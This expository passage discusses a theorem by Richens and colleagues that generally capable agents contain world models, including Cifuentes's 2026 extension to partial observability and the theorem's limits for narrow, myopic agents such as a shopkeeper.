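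The theorem does imply that an agent can't become generally good with people without learning from some source how people respond. It also implies that if an agent becomes good at almost every goal in a simulator that meets the theorem's conditions, its policy contains an accurate model of the simulated people, including their unrealistic habits.

Real social settings often don't meet the theorem's conditions, just as they often don't meet those of the theorems on domain randomization. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can see the full state of its environment, that the environment's rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and agents that act partly at random. However, the proof uses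 goals about the hidden facts themselves, such as winning a client's trust. Cifuentes notes that an agent can do perfectly well on goals about what it can observe, such as getting a signature, without knowing the hidden facts.

Narrow skills also fall outside the theorem. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action needs no such model. For example, a shopkeeper trying to make a sale needs to know which offer customers are most likely to accept, but not how likely they are to accept it. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a program that runs a department than to one that sells bicycles. Richens and colleagues add that where no one can learn an accurate model in advance, an agent will have to learn partly on the job, at the speed its surroundings allow.
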